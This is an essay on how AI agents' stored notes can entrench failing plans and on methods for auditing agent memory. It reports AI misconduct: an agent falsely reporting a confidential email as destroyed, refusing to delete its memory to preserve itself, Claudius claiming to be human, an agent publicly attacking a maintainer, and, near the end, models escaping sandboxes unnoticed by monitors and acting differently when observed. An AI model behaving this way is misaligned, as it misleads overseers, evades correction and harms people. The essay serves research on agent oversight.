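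While playing Pokémon, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to get past a thirsty guard and spent many hours looking for tea to give him, although the tea exists only in a later remake of the game. It also sometimes let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, because the game then moves the player back to a healing centre. This costs the player half their money, and Gemini could usually have walked out instead.

These runs support both bias and failed correction, because the model reread false text, acted on it, and was slow to abandon it despite repeated failure. They don't show the model defending an earlier choice, since the idea about the tea came from its training. Gemini also didn't need to stake more on each attempt. In a second run, the developer told it to play as if it were new to the game, and it disproved several of its false beliefs. It finished the game both times, so even a badly poisoned memory did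 not trap it permanently.

The AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, has given agents their own computers and memories since April 2025. One agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, attributed its problems to software bugs, though it was often clicking in the wrong place, and published a plea for help. A saved note that the software was broken would have led it to interpret the next day's misclicks as more bugs. But a model that misclicks every day could reach the same conclusion each time without a note.

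### The meeting that never happened

In Project Vend, a false note may have helped an agent abandon a false belief. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius kept notes on things like its cash flow.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have gone in person to the Simpsons' fictional home address to sign a contract. The next morning, it promised to deliver products to customers while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that a language model cannot do this, Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

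Up to this point, the story resembles the breakdowns at the simulated vending machine, with each challenge followed by larger false claims. Then Claudius noticed it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. It gave staff this explanation and stopped claiming to be human.

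The invented meeting could have helped Claudius drop its claim by making the mistake seem not to be its fault. Aronson's version of dissonance theory would predict a search for such an excuse. So the wish to stay consistent with one's past, which is supposed to keep an agent committed, might also let it change course if it can find a story that excuses what it did before.

However, Claudius may have settled on the story before writing the note. The recovery took less than a day, and the explanation could have influenced Claudius through the conversation even if it never reread the note. Anthropic thinks the date seemed to offer a way out but does not know how Claudius recovered. Replaying the conversation with and without the note could show whether the note mattered.

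Even if the note helped, it replaced one false belief with another. Claudius's memory now contained a report that people at Anthropic had tampered with its beliefs, which might have made it less likely to accept a true correction later.

In its ordinary business, Claudius was inconsistent about sticking to a course. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer mentioned that a fridge next to the shop had it for free, so it failed to correct a mistake, but the stakes did not rise. It also agreed that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff. It announced a plan to end discount codes, but the plan did not hold it to this better course, and it was offering codes again within days.

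Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful shop run by newer Claude models. Claudius now had a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, and the two sometimes chatted all night. Their congratulations on a few hundred dollars of revenue grew into messages about "eternal transcendence", and Claudius listed 27 notes that documented the achievement. Each agent was replying to the other's latest message, though, and the report doesn't mention either of them rereading the notes. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the problem.

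People could also talk these agents out of a plan. Seymour Cash supported a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, then cancelled it when an employee explained that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered to hire a security guard at $10 an hour and backed down when somebody objected that it had no authority to hire anyone. Neither plan had a long history, though, and an agent with three months of notes in favour of a plan might have been harder to persuade.

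The shop did better when stored text recorded facts or required a check. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. Its instructions also required it to research a product before quoting a price and delivery time, and its quotes became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. But because people wrote them, they show that a good checklist helps, not that an agent's own notes do.

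### 707 edits in 22 days

*Agents of Chaos* provides the fullest record of agents editing their own files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 looking for weaknesses in a group of OpenClaw agents, which could rewrite even their own operating instructions. A web page from the study, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), presents data on three of the agents over 22 days. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. This Mira is unrelated to the Mira in Emergence World.

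The three agents made 707 edits to text files, or about eleven per agent per day. Of these, 71 were to MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw puts into the context on every turn. The other files included logs, task lists and long essays, many of which would affect an agent only if it opened them again. So the total is a poor measure of how much the agents' writing influenced them.

It is also unclear how much of the writing the agents initiated themselves. According to the web page, no researcher prompted the essays. But according to the paper, people initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the features that let them act alone, even when told to be autonomous. Both accounts can be true if the essays were exceptions.

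An agent named Ash made growing concessions after a person blamed it. Ash had published an account of its work that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered a remedy, but the researcher rejected this and every later offer as inadequate. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server altogether, and it stopped helping people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

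This is the clearest case of raised stakes in these records, because the agent gave up more with each concession. But the pressure came from a person in a live conversation, not from Ash's notes. *Agents of Chaos* suggests that training to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash vulnerable. Ash's earlier apologies, still in its context, may have made each new demand harder to refuse, but a model that simply gives in to upset people would have behaved the same way.

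Ash's memory also limited the concessions. Ash removed the researchers' names from its files but refused to delete all of MEMORY.md, on the grounds that it would cease to exist as a coherent agent. In Emergence World, the other Mira cited coherence to explain a vote for its own deletion, so a concern for coherence can evidently lead agents either to protect themselves or to vote for their own deletion.

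The dispute ended when Ash's owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it could remove anyone who wanted Ash gone. After more than an hour of promising to leave, Ash immediately agreed to stay. It had also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote.

Another episode shows how a false entry can begin. Ash tried to destroy a confidential email by resetting its email program, then reported that the email was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. The next day, when the owner asked for a summary to post, Ash described the reset as a success. The paper warns that later decisions may rely on such false reports, though none did in this episode.

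The strongest evidence that stored text changed an agent's actions involves text that somebody else controlled. Ash and a researcher wrote rules for the chat server together, and Ash saved a link to them in its memory. The researcher later changed the rules. When asked to apply them, Ash removed several people from the server. Ash's reading of the rules and its actions are both on record. Ash showed a form of bias by following the new rules because it had accepted the earlier ones, without asking whether the new ones made sense. But it had to be reminded of the rules, and it was no longer following its own words.

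Written summaries helped another agent, Mira, change course. Doug had refused a researcher's request to move files, and Mira had agreed to a similar one. After both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira accepted this and said it would refuse such requests from then on. Mira's summary led to a correction because an agent with different experience read it. Both agents ran on the same model, so a different history was enough to make Doug's second opinion useful.

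### Who told the agent not to back down?

A case from February 2026 looks like escalation outside any experiment. Willison (2026) describes an agent, apparently running on OpenClaw, that proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting software package. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent responded with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice.

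After a single setback, the agent escalated from a small code change to a public attack on a person. Its identity file may explain why. The agent's owner, who remained anonymous, later published the file, which told the agent to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. OpenClaw loads identity files by default, so the agent had almost certainly read those lines before it wrote the post.

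It is still unclear who wrote these lines. The owner had written part of the file but could not say where some of the lines had come from, and the agent was able to edit it. If the owner wrote the line about not standing down, the agent was following an instruction, much as o4-mini did when Barkett and colleagues cast it as a loyal vice president. If the agent added the line after an earlier argument, its own writing may have made it more aggressive in the next one, which would be the best example yet of memory causing escalation. A dated history of the file, with the author of each change, would show who added the line.

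The agent also published an apology soon afterwards. The apology may have been no more sincere than the attack, but it shows that the identity file did not commit the agent to continuing the fight.

### The runs that nobody writes about

These cases became known because something odd happened in them. An agent that keeps a diary for a month, changes supplier after two late deliveries and makes a small profit is unlikely to get a blog post. *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that its researchers were looking for weaknesses and that a single success was enough to prove one existed. In one case, several of them failed to impersonate an agent's owner before somebody succeeded. They did not record every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the study. Many of Claudius's customers were also trying to make it misbehave.

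The fact that nearly all the agents in these stories kept notes is also weak evidence that notes make agents go wrong. If 95 per cent of long-running agents keep notes, and notes have no effect on whether an agent goes wrong, then about 95 per cent of the agents that go wrong will still have kept notes. To tell whether notes matter, we would need to know how often agents without them go wrong, and hardly anyone runs an agent for weeks without notes.

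Tests that report every run avoid some of this selection. But Backlund and Petersson ran each model only five times, and a model that breaks down in a fifth of its runs would have no breakdowns in five runs about one time in three. Most tests of this kind also score agents mainly by how much money they make. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer tests trace gains and losses to particular actions, but none of the records discussed here traces a loss to a particular note.

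Differences between models also make comparison harder. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* describes an experiment in which Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok the same starting prompt and $20 each. The stations developed very different personalities, but each had a different model as well as a different history, so either could be responsible. Using four copies of one model would have been more informative. If those stations had also developed different, lasting styles, their histories would be the likely cause, and swapping their notes would test this directly.

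A simulated vending machine would suit such an experiment well, because its score is clear and no real customer can interfere. One group of agents would have the usual memory stores, and another could write notes but not read them. If 40 per cent of runs broke down in the first group and 20 per cent in the second, the experimenters would need about 80 runs per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 25 million tokens per run, as in the original test, the 160 runs would use four billion tokens.

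## Can auditing an agent's memory prevent lock-in?

An audit can find notes that are false, badly sourced or out of date, and show which notes change what the agent does. Some audit methods have been tested in experiments, while others exist only as designs. Nobody appears to have tested whether auditing stops an agent from committing further to a failing course of action.

In a memory audit, a person or another system checks stored memories for accuracy, origin and effect on behaviour. Developers most often leave out the check for effect. According to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), current systems let users see what is in memory but do not show what each entry does.

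### Four checks on one note

Suppose the shop's agent has this note in its memory: "Order 14 came three days late because of the port strike. A is dependable." An auditor needs to ask four questions about it.

To check whether the note is true, the auditor compares it with evidence the agent did not write. The delivery record shows whether order 14 was late. The port's notices show whether there was a strike that week, and the shipping papers show whether the order went through that port. No record shows directly whether supplier A is "dependable", so the auditor has to pick a measure, such as the share of A's last twenty orders that arrived on time, and calculate the same figure for supplier B.

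**Where did it come from?** The auditor traces the note back to the log and finds that A's sales representative, who had an interest in blaming the strike, said it was only *probably* the cause. A later note that blames outside events for order 19 relies on the same remark, so it adds no support for the explanation.

**Does the explanation still hold?** Order 19 was also late, and the strike had ended by then. Even if the strike did delay order 14, that is no longer a reason to expect A's next delivery on time.

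**Does it change behaviour?** The auditor runs the next purchasing decision with the note and without it, many times each, and compares the orders.

A note can pass three of these checks and fail the fourth. "The shop has ordered from A eleven times" may be true, well sourced and up to date, but it's no reason to order from A again. Only the check on behaviour would reveal that the agent treats it as a reason. A false note that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour is less urgent to correct.

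### Measuring drift from the original record

An auditor can trace a note to its source only if the source still exists. An append-only log preserves sources because new entries, including corrections, can be added but old ones are never changed or deleted. The agent can still write summaries, which an auditor can compare with the log. Keeping the log may also help the agent, since agents in several earlier experiments did better with raw records than with their own rewritten lessons.

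Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, build a framework on this idea, called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM. It pairs a working memory that the agent can rewrite with an append-only log of raw observations. They measure how far the working memory has drifted as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the working memory and K is the reference record. E turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Drift is 0 when the working memory has the same meaning as the record.

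SSGM periodically corrects the working memory against the log. If each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, T rewrites add at most Tε. Correcting the memory every N rewrites limits the drift to Nε plus any error the correction leaves. For example, if ε is 0.002, the drift after 500 rewrites is at most 1.0 without corrections, and at most 0.04 plus the leftover error if the memory is corrected every 20 rewrites.

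This result is weaker than it looks. Both figures are upper limits, so the uncorrected memory might drift very little in practice. The proof also assumes that the correction step works, but a developer would want to know whether it does.

The measure could also miss the errors that matter most here. "Probably the port strike, unconfirmed" and "the port strike" are close in meaning, so δ would probably stay small even if a summary dropped the doubt. A summary that faithfully repeats the sales representative's guess has not drifted from the log, even if the guess was wrong. Lam and colleagues distinguish the log from an ideal record of the truth, but a working system has only the log to compare against.

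Lam and colleagues propose SSGM but report no experiments on it. They list three hypotheses for others to test: that drift levels off under their scheme, that limits on who can read which memories reduce leaks between users, and that checking each new memory for contradictions slows the agent.

### Labels and expiry dates

The sample note runs an observation, a guess and a conclusion together. An agent could store them separately, with labels:

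| Claim | Kind | Source | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14 arrived three days late | Observation | Delivery record | Never |
| The port strike caused the delay | Another person's guess | A's sales representative | Before anyone relies on it |
| A is dependable | The agent's inference | The two claims above | After each delivery |

These labels let a later reader see that the conclusion about A rests on one unconfirmed guess. Kwon's tests suggest that a separate field for certainty survives shortening better than a remark in brackets, though it often disappears too.

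Lam and colleagues would go further and attach a cryptographic signature to each memory to prove that it came from a trusted source. The signature would expose a note inserted by an attacker but not the agent's own bad inferences, because those would also carry valid signatures.

Origin labels can also be wrong. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program for running long-lived agents, designed to make every decision traceable. During a trial in March 2026, the main agent delegated work to helper agents, which had a tool for asking a human questions. The tool fed their questions into the main agent's input as if the human operator had typed them. The main agent noticed that its conversations looked odd and worked out the cause, and Brady replaced the tool. Until then, even a complete log would have labeled the helpers' questions as the operator's.

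Expiry dates deal with notes that were once right. Springdrift lowers its confidence in a stored fact over time:

c(t) = c(0) × 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is 30 days by default, so a fact that starts with a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after a month and 0.23 after two. When two facts conflict, the software keeps the one with the higher confidence. If it compares the reduced values, a claim stored at 0.95 will override a new observation stored at 0.6 until the claim is about 20 days old. Brady's trial lasted 23 days, less than one half-life, so it provides little evidence of how well the decay works.

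SSGM instead gives each memory a weight of exp(−(t/η)^κ), where t is the time since the agent last successfully *retrieved* the memory, η sets the speed of forgetting, and κ sets the shape of the curve. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, the weight of a memory that nobody retrieves for 30 days falls to 0.37. But if the agent retrieves "A is dependable" every Monday, t returns to zero each time and the weight never falls below 0.79. The notes with the most influence would then be the last to expire. The 2023 scoring rule for retrieval has the same flaw. Counting from the last time someone *verified* the note would avoid it.

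One rate of decay also can't suit every fact. A price quote may be out of date in a week, while a supplier's address may stay correct for years. It would be better to store each claim with a date and a way to check it. When the claim "B is too expensive" expires, the agent should ask B for a new quote instead of just forgetting B's prices. This could help an agent that has stopped looking for evidence that would prove it wrong, whereas checking its memory against the log can't.

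### Checking a claim before storing it

An agent can also try to keep errors out of memory in the first place. The method called ConsistencyGate, from Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, works in three steps:

1. A model extracts a claim from a source, such as a conversation or a document.
2. The software shows the model the claim with its source and asks how strongly the source supports it, from 0 to 1. It asks five times.
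3. The software averages the five scores. It stores the claim if the average is at least 0.7 and discards it otherwise.

Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 average 0.68, so the software would discard that claim.

Zhang and Li built three tests in which half the claims were false. One used five short invented texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. The other two used long conversations from existing datasets, and the researchers made false claims by changing a single detail of true ones, for example by moving someone's former home from Sweden to Germany. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. The counts were calculated from the rates in the paper.

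| Test | True claims stored | False claims stored | Share of stored claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented texts | All | About 1 in 80 | 1.2% |
| Long conversations | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Conversations about the speakers' lives | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

Without the gate, half the stored claims would have been false in every test. On the invented texts, the gate was almost perfect, and the agent's answers improved from 0.47 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang and Li treat this as a best case, because the texts were short and the false claims were easy to spot. In the conversations about people's lives, the gate let through more than half the false claims. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better on the long conversations, storing 34 of the 50 true claims and 8 of the 50 false ones.

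The gate accepted some false claims and rejected some true ones. It gave 1.0 to the false claim that two people had attended a dance class together, apparently because memory already mentioned one of them going to a class. It gave 0 to the true claim that a man called Calvin had gone to a car show with his father, because the supporting text was part of a longer sentence about something else. Rejecting true claims is a serious problem if one of them is the complaint that should end the relationship with supplier A. The software could store rejected claims with an "unverified" label instead of throwing them away.

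Before the conversation tests, Zhang and Li put the correct version of each claim into memory. The gate then searched memory for support, so the tests mostly measured whether it could detect a claim that contradicted what was already stored. If a locked-in agent's memory already held the false version, the same gate might well reject the correction.

Checking memories on entry can cause lock-in as well as prevent it. SSGM rejects any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts. Lam and colleagues warn that strict filtering could lead to "knowledge ossification", in which the agent can't accept even a user's change of address. If "A is dependable" got into the core facts early, SSGM would reject every later complaint about A.

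### Why five answers can be no better than one

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps only if its mistakes vary. Suppose a model answers yes or no about each claim, is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and goes with the majority of five answers. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But if the model always gets the same fifth of the claims wrong, all five answers will agree on each of those claims, and the majority will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

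Zhang and Li's results look much more like the second case. On the invented texts, with a more lenient threshold than recommended, 6.9 per cent of the claims that Qwen2.5-32B stored were false when it scored each claim once, and 5.6 per cent when it scored each claim ten times. Scoring ten times would have removed nearly all the mistakes if they were independent. Raising the threshold to 0.7 helped far more than repeated scoring.

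Zhang and Li acknowledge that agreement is only a proxy for correctness. They expect the model to keep approving a plausible error if spotting it requires knowledge that isn't in the source. The gate also checks whether the source supports the claim, not whether the source is right. If A's representative had said flatly that the port strike delayed order 14, the claim would qualify for storage whether or not it was true.

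The same weakness affects any auditor that resembles the agent. A second copy of the model may find the representative's story as convincing as the first did. A different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. A delivery record helps more because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

### Approving and undoing changes

An identity file needs stricter control than a diary because an agent may read it before every decision. In a simple procedure, the agent would propose a change and give its reason, and the software would keep loading the old version until a person approved the new one. The software would also keep every version with its date and author. That record would have shown who wrote the combative lines in the matplotlib case.

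The reviewer also needs time to read the proposals. The three OpenClaw agents that kept rewriting their own files would have generated about 32 requests a day, which most owners would soon approve without looking. Their edits to MEMORY.md came to only about three a day, so reviewing just those would be manageable. The reviewer should compare each proposal with both the current version and the last one that someone examined carefully, since small changes can add up to a large one.

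Springdrift goes further and has the operator write the agent's lasting commitments. It also records events in ten append-only stores and saves dated copies of its data, so an operator can trace any fact to when the agent stored it. Brady demonstrates this with a 56-second episode. The logs show the safety check on the input, the software's choice of model, six model calls and five tool calls. He says the agent diagnosed a fault in its own records during this episode, but he dates the episode to 28 March and elsewhere dates the diagnosis to 15 March.

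The trial involved one agent and one operator, and Brady did not compare the system with versions missing particular parts. He tested its retrieval on 800 artificial cases, where 95.6 per cent of the results were relevant, compared with 92.0 per cent for a standard method. He also tested its rules for resolving conflicts between norms. Neither test addressed whether append-only records or operator-written commitments prevent lock-in.

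Returning to an earlier state is harder than keeping a copy of it. Restoring one file can leave the old behaviour largely in place if other files still encourage it, as the experiments with edited self-descriptions showed. Restoring everything to the same date also discards whatever the agent has learned since. The software could instead rebuild the memory from an append-only log, skipping the bad entry and everything the agent derived from it. This would require every entry to list the entries it was based on, and nobody appears to have tested it on an agent that was stuck in a failing course of action.

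### Replaying a decision with the note changed

If an agent always reads the same number of notes before each order, even a long history of which notes it read may not show whether they affected its choices. Suppose that it reads three notes each time and chooses A in 80 per cent of cases. It might choose A 20 per cent of the time with no notes, with each note adding 20 percentage points, or it might choose A 80 per cent of the time regardless of the notes. Both explanations fit the same history, and *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* proves that this is a general problem when the number of retrieved memories is fixed.

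Judging notes by results can mislead in the same way. Springdrift ranks past cases partly by the formula (successes + 1) / (retrievals + 2). A case retrieved ten times, with eight successes, scores 0.75 even if the agent would have succeeded eight times without it. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investments, criticizes several well-known memory systems for a similar reason.

The strongest audit applies the replay suggested for Mira's vote in Emergence World to a single note. The auditor reruns one saved decision many times with different versions of the note:

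| Version of the note | What the comparison with the original tests |
|---|---|
| Removed | Whether the note has any effect |
| Replaced by an unrelated sentence of the same length | Whether the effect comes from its content |
| Reversed, to "A is unreliable" | Whether the agent follows what the note claims |
| Attributed to another agent | Whether it matters that the agent wrote the note itself |

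The auditor should record the size of the order as well as the supplier. A note that doesn't change which supplier the agent chooses could still lead it to double the quantity, which would be evidence of rising stakes.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, come closest to this design. They altered the records that agents based on GPT-6 Astra read before deciding, and allowed for the fact that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. They ran each version twice and calculated

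effect = disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions

If the agent chooses A both times with the original note, and A once and B once with the altered note, its choices differ in half of the pairings between the two versions. But disagreement within the versions also averages one half (0 for the original note and 1 for the altered one), so the effect is 0. If the agent chooses A both times with the original note and B both times with the altered one, the effect is 1.

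In one experiment, the model read 24 records of earlier choices and their scores, then chose among four ways of selecting data for a small medical or wine-quality classifier. Swapping the scores between choices had an effect of 0.81, while moving whole records to different positions had an effect of 0, so the model was evidently following the scores rather than the order of the records.

Two further experiments let the agent gather new evidence after reading false records. In one, it read eight past trials, ran three new ones and submitted a final design from 96 possibilities. Swapping the old scores lowered its final result from 0.618 to 0.359, although its three new trials gave accurate results. A much cruder method, running three random trials and then picking the best recorded score, would have given 0.443 with the same false records. In the other experiment, the agent had to fix 24 bugs,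 with twelve possible fixes for each. False records changed its initial choice in 60 per cent of runs but its final choice in only 17 per cent.

The agent probably recovered more easily from the false debugging records because trying a bad fix exposes it at once. With only three trials for 96 designs, most of the false scores were never tested. These results are direct evidence that a false record can persist despite fresh evidence. But the researchers altered the records themselves, the consequences of a mistake did not grow from one step to the next, and the researchers did not vary who had written an entry. Wang and Koch varied the supposed author of an earlier answer, but in a single sentence of the prompt, not in an agent's stored memory.

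Other studies remove or replace notes without reversing them. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), researchers stopped agents at the point where they lost their earlier context and had to rely on saved notes. They then continued each run with the notes intact, blank or taken from a different task, keeping everything else the same. Blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5. The notes affected what the agents did and, on the whole, helped them.

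Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found that altering the lessons agents had summarized from past attempts affected their success much less than altering the raw records. They tested four memory systems on tasks such as shopping online and answering factual questions. Emptying or replacing the raw records often lowered success sharply. Corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with strings of symbols, usually made little difference. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them lowered success, but replacing them with meaningless characters had hardly any effect.

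If this holds generally, auditors could waste a lot of time correcting lessons that the agent ignores. But Zhao and colleagues mainly measured how often agents succeeded, and an agent could act quite differently and succeed just as often. A lesson can also do damage in particular cases even if it has little effect on average. The study looked at web tasks that an agent failed with the lessons but completed without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, between 27 and 33 per cent of these failures came from relying on assumptions in the lessons that didn't match the page.

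An auditor also has to judge what the agent should have done. If removing an accurate delivery record changes the order, the agent was using its memory properly. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* makes the general point that the size of a change can't identify a false memory unless one knows which change to expect. In the shop, the auditor would have to work out from the delivery times and prices whether A was still the better choice.

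Clearing a memory is also different from never having had one. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), which tested robots by clearing and restoring their memories partway through a task, notes that a cleared memory soon refills with new observations. By then, the old memory may already have affected where the robot is. Likewise, deleting the note about A today would not undo last week's order.

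### Notes that do harm together

An audit that removes one note at a time can miss harmful notes that have the same effect. Suppose two notes praise supplier A, and either is enough to make the agent order from it. If the audit removes one, the agent still orders from A because of the other, so both notes pass. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this the redundant-harm blind spot.

Their solution is to add the notes in random order and record how much each one changes the result. Suppose the decision scores 1 without the two notes and 0 with either or both. Whichever note is added first lowers the score by 1, and the other doesn't change it. Each note comes first half the time, so each averages −0.5, and the audit identifies both. This average is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a joint result among the people who produced it.

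Yang and colleagues planted harmful notes in the memories of ten long conversations. Their method restored correct performance in 82.3 per cent of cases, 25.5 percentage points more than removing notes one at a time. It hides the harmful notes for the current question but leaves the stored memory unchanged, because a note that misleads the agent now may be useful later. The method needs a way to score each answer. Researchers running an experiment know the right answer, but the shop's owner usually doesn't know in advance which order is best.

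The "Tuesday" example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* shows that some notes do no harm until there are enough of them. The agent correctly answered 50 to a new question when its context held up to eight memories of doubling on a Tuesday, but doubled the answer to 100 when it held twelve or more. An auditor who tested each memory separately would have approved them all.

### Cost and private data

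Testing combinations of notes soon takes many runs, because twenty notes have more than a million combinations. By the error limit in Yang and colleagues' paper, estimating every note's average to within 0.2 of the true figure, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 335 random orders, or up to 6,700 runs of a single decision. Fewer might be enough in practice, but most audits would have to be limited to high-stakes decisions and notes that the agent reads often.

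A better choice of combinations can reduce the amount of testing needed. *MemTrial* estimates the effects of four factors from eight of their sixteen combinations. For the shop, the factors might be the note about A, a note about B, a line in the identity file and the name of the author. However, the estimate for each factor also includes any effect that appears only when the other three occur together, which could be misleading if notes are harmful mainly in groups.

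Checking claims as they enter memory is comparatively fast. ConsistencyGate's five questions took about a third of a second per claim. A version that reads the model's probability of answering "yes" to one question took less than 30 milliseconds. It did better than the five-question version on short texts but worse on long conversations.

An audit can also expose private information. A personal assistant's log may contain emails, health details and remarks by people who never agreed to an inspection, and an append-only log is designed to keep them. If one of these people asks the owner to delete their data, the owner can't do so and keep the record complete. Checking whether a note is true requires someone or something to read it, but software can test a note's effect by hiding it and comparing the results, without anyone reading it.

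### Reasons that never reach the notes

A note can be accurate, well sourced and easy to read and still leave out why the agent acted. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that this problem is growing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An agent's notes would be part of that evidence. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected.

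According to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models in the same tests solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

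These tests concerned the reasoning that models write while they work, not the notes they save for later. But if a model can solve a hard problem without writing anything down, it can choose a supplier that way too. Its diary might then contain a sensible explanation of the order that had little to do with how the model made the choice. AISI explicitly told the models to omit things, so the results don't show how often agents leave out their reasons unprompted.

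The replay test avoids part of this difficulty because it measures a note's effect on the agent's behaviour, which it can do even if the agent wasn't candid when it wrote the note. If the agent keeps ordering from A after the auditor has hidden every note in A's favour, something else must be the cause, perhaps its instructions, its training or the prices in its context, but the test can't show which.

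Watching only the agent's actions has limits too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

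AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, so a memory auditor may share the agent's blind spots. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when observed. This is a particular problem for replays, because an agent that recognises a repeated purchasing decision as a test might order more cautiously than it would in the shop. The auditor would then clear a note that still does harm in normal use.

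## What else can make an agent abandon a failing course?

Without changing the agent's notes, an owner can also set a stopping point before the work starts, let someone else decide whether to continue, or have the software block further spending. Researchers tried several of these remedies on people long before anyone tried them on agents, with mixed results.

### Remedies tried on people

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared six remedies. Three reduced how much people invested in a project after bad results: setting a minimum target and changing policy if the project missed it, making failure less threatening, and telling people that others would judge how they made the decision. Writing out the pros and cons of each option beforehand did not help, according to the review by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.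 Telling people that others would judge them on the results of their first choice made them invest more.

The findings on accountability now look doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed 2021 attempt to reproduce them. Neither of its two experiments found any effect, although the second used a stronger form of accountability than the original study. The replication did not test minimum targets, so that result still stands but is unconfirmed.

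In their review, Pala and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by Boulding and others on failing new products. The most effective remedies were setting a stopping rule in advance and having a different person make the later decision. Better information alone did not help, because managers distorted it to justify carrying on. The study also tested stopping rules that people wrote for themselves, but Pala and colleagues don't list these among the most effective. This is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent write its own stopping rules.

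Information seemed to help in Pala and colleagues' experiment. Students backed a supermarket's discount strategy and then learned that it was going badly. Those given no further help invested an average of 624,000 euros more in it, out of a possible million. The average was 489,000 for those given a list of relevant factors and 433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affected one another. Only the diagram's effect was clearly larger than chance would explain.

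The evidence on replacing the person who made the first choice is also mixed. Dunegan and colleagues tested this in a working organisation and found support only under some conditions. FORRT's entry for Staw lists a 2022 replication on the same question and records its outcome as mixed.

A new decision-maker may take over the old commitment. In the three experiments of *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), people invested more in someone else's failing programme when they had taken that person's perspective or the two depended on each other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that newcomers who already prefer the chosen option also carry on. A replacement therefore works best if the newcomer has no bond with the first decision-maker and doesn't share their preferences.

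### Eighty units spent, thirty to go

Suppose the shop's agent has a budget of 100 units to build a tool that forecasts sales, and it has spent 80. Finishing the tool would cost another 30, and the expected return is 20.

| | Stop now | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Already spent | −80 | −80 |
| Still to spend | 0 | −30 |
| Expected return | 0 | +20 |
| Total | −80 | −90 |

The 80 is in both columns, so it cannot affect which total is higher. Finishing is worse by 10. If the expected return were 40, finishing would be better by 10, even though the project would still lose 70 overall. A reviewer who then cancelled it because it had already cost too much would be making the sunk-cost mistake in reverse.

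A spending limit alone would produce the worst outcome here. Only 20 units of the budget remain, so the agent would spend those, hit the limit with an unfinished tool, and lose 100. The software needs to compare the cost of finishing with the remaining budget before the agent spends what is left.

The table also leaves out anything the shop might gain or owe by stopping. If the shop could sell the half-built tool for 5, stopping would be better by 15. If it had promised the tool to a customer and would owe 15 for not delivering it, finishing would be better by 5.

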